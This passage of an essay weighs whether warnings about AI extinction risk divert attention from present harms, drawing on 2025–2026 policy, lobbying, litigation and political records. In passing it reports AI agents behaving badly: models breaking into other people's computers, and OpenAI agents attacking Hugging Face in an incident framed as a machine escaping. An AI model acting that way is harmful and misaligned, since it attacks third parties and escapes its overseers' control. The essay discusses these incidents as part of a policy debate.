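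Another example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made their developers legally liable. Its supporters talked about catastrophe, but this does not seem to have diverted attention from the companies, since the bill came close to making them liable. Most of the large AI companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

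Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This seems wrong. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI would not come alive any more than a toaster would, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

O'Sullivan cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, eleven months before the essay appeared. If talk of extinction were drawing attention away from present harms, we would expect governments to have added rules on extinction risk while neglecting present harms, but the record of 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

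| Government | Rules for the most advanced AI | Rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties in January 2025; by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models | The same revocation ended Biden's measures on civil rights and labour; Trump signed a law against faked intimate images in May 2025 |
| California | Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill against leaving dismissals to software alone |
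| European Union | Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing |
| United Kingdom | The government kept its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | It said that the institute would not focus on bias |

In Washington, a president who wanted less regulation of both kinds removed the rules for advanced AI and the rules on civil rights together. Europe, Britain and Newsom's veto of California's dismissals bill fit the critics' account much better, but even there the official reasons had little to do with extinction. The Commission was worried about competitiveness and about technical standards that were not ready, and Newsom thought the bill too broad. A critic could answer that lobbyists find it easier to weaken rules on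 hiring software while attention is on something more dramatic. That is plausible, but showing it would take evidence from inside the negotiations.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the claim into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks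 down.

They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from a training set might greatly reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent loss of control, so someone has to choose how much effort to give each problem. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument, but not to ignore it. A more serious weakness is that their political evidence ends in 2024 and relies partly on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in the month their paper appeared. They show that critics have not proved distraction, but they don't rule it out.

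### What the companies gained

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to an enormous future harm, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He notes that several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them followed it. He doubts that the executives secretly agreed on this strategy and thinks they more likely noticed that it worked.

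O'Sullivan also mentions that the nuclear industry always played down its own catastrophes. This comparison helps the other side, because it shows that companies normally play down the danger when their product might kill people, since frightened customers and governments are usually bad for business. O'Sullivan answers that investors hear the warning as a boast, and that a company that may be building humanity's last invention does not have to explain its losses. But that would explain a few speeches about the power of AI better than it explains detailed reports of a company's own models breaking into other people's computers.

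Another possible gain is protection from competitors. In 2023 a writer in The Nation pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed rules that only well-funded companies could meet, at about the time he threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over its rules. Hussain (2026), in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?*, describes an investigation that made a similar charge against OpenAI and Anthropic three years later.

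Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, warned in September that the more immediate danger was letting AI's builders decide how the public governs them. A month later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. So a company that had warned the public about AI was privately proposing rather mild rules for itself, which is close to what Stoller predicted. Yet the loudest objections came from safety advocates, whose fear of rogue AI made them harder to satisfy, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state laws.

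The White House accord of September 2026 also fits the critics' case, because it is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If Congress decides that the accord makes legislation unnecessary, the companies will have gained a lot. But the accord could make legislation more likely if auditors find serious faults and publish them.

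The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is harder to describe as a gain. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission, which protects American consumers, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the company said that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models. The commission is using an old power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so at least one of the regulators that Bode had given up on was still issuing subpoenas. Its questions arose from incidents in which agents behaved badly, and they concern the companies' conduct.

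The critics' better point is that a company with something to gain from talk of rogue AI should not be the main source of advice on how to deal with the danger. Even a clear gain would not show that companies had invented the danger.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking corporate power, takes superintelligence seriously, although the diversion claim implies that he should find talk of it a distraction. In October 2025 his Senate staff published a report on the jobs that AI might destroy, and he called for a shorter working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December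 he called AI a national emergency, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Sanders is only one senator, but he shows that a person can hold both fears and use one to strengthen the other. Someone who already distrusts a handful of very rich companies has an extra reason not to let them build something they may be unable to control. Voters also seem able to hold both concerns. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, two months after the risk of extinction from AI became mainstream news. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution.

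Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan connect the two concerns differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how people and organisations adapt than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow. They want institutional reform and a society better able to withstand shocks, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Like O'Sullivan, they think people are neglecting institutions, but they don't ask anyone to stop thinking about advanced AI. A hospital with good backups and trained staff is safer whether a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned agent attacks its computers.

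*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may worsen other dangers to humanity's survival. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would find it harder to negotiate a treaty or respond to a pandemic. If so, work to reduce misinformation would also help reduce the risk of extinction.

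The two concerns still sometimes compete for attention. A ban on superintelligence would not help warehouse workers, and Congress could spend all of 2027 debating a ban without getting to those workers' problems. Sanders's bill would divert attention in this limited sense if his colleagues debated it instead of a labour law that would have passed. Such a law is hard to name, given how little Congress has passed on either subject.

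### Blaming the machine

Talk of rogue AI could also divert blame. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, calls "AI going rogue" the latest version of an old legal shield. The English crown treated the East India Company as a legal person, and American courts later gave corporations constitutional rights, which in his view helped the people behind them avoid responsibility. He thinks OpenAI used a similar shield after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The public heard much more about an escaped autonomous machine than about flawed protocols, reckless competition and weak regulation.

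A company has tried this defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger took the airline to a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount for bereaved relatives. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot was a simple customer-service tool that nobody had described as rogue, so a company does not need a story about superintelligence to try blaming its software. The Israeli officers who felt absolved because a machine had picked their targets did not need such a story either, since the machine had done what they wanted.

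Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said people must keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thought many of the right principles were already known, but that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

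Ahmadzai's warning is compatible with believing in misalignment. An AI system can be misaligned without being a person, a legal subject or anything that deserves punishment. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they took every precaution, and blaming the tiger is not a defence. The more unpredictable the animal, the stronger the case for holding its keeper responsible. Ahmadzai is right that a company may prefer to talk about its AI system instead of itself. The remedy is to ask who is responsible for the system, and denying that the system is dangerous would only make that question seem less urgent.

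Some lawmakers have begun to write this into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. If Congress passed it, a company that told a court its model had gone rogue would be admitting to the kind of unintended action that the act makes it liable for.
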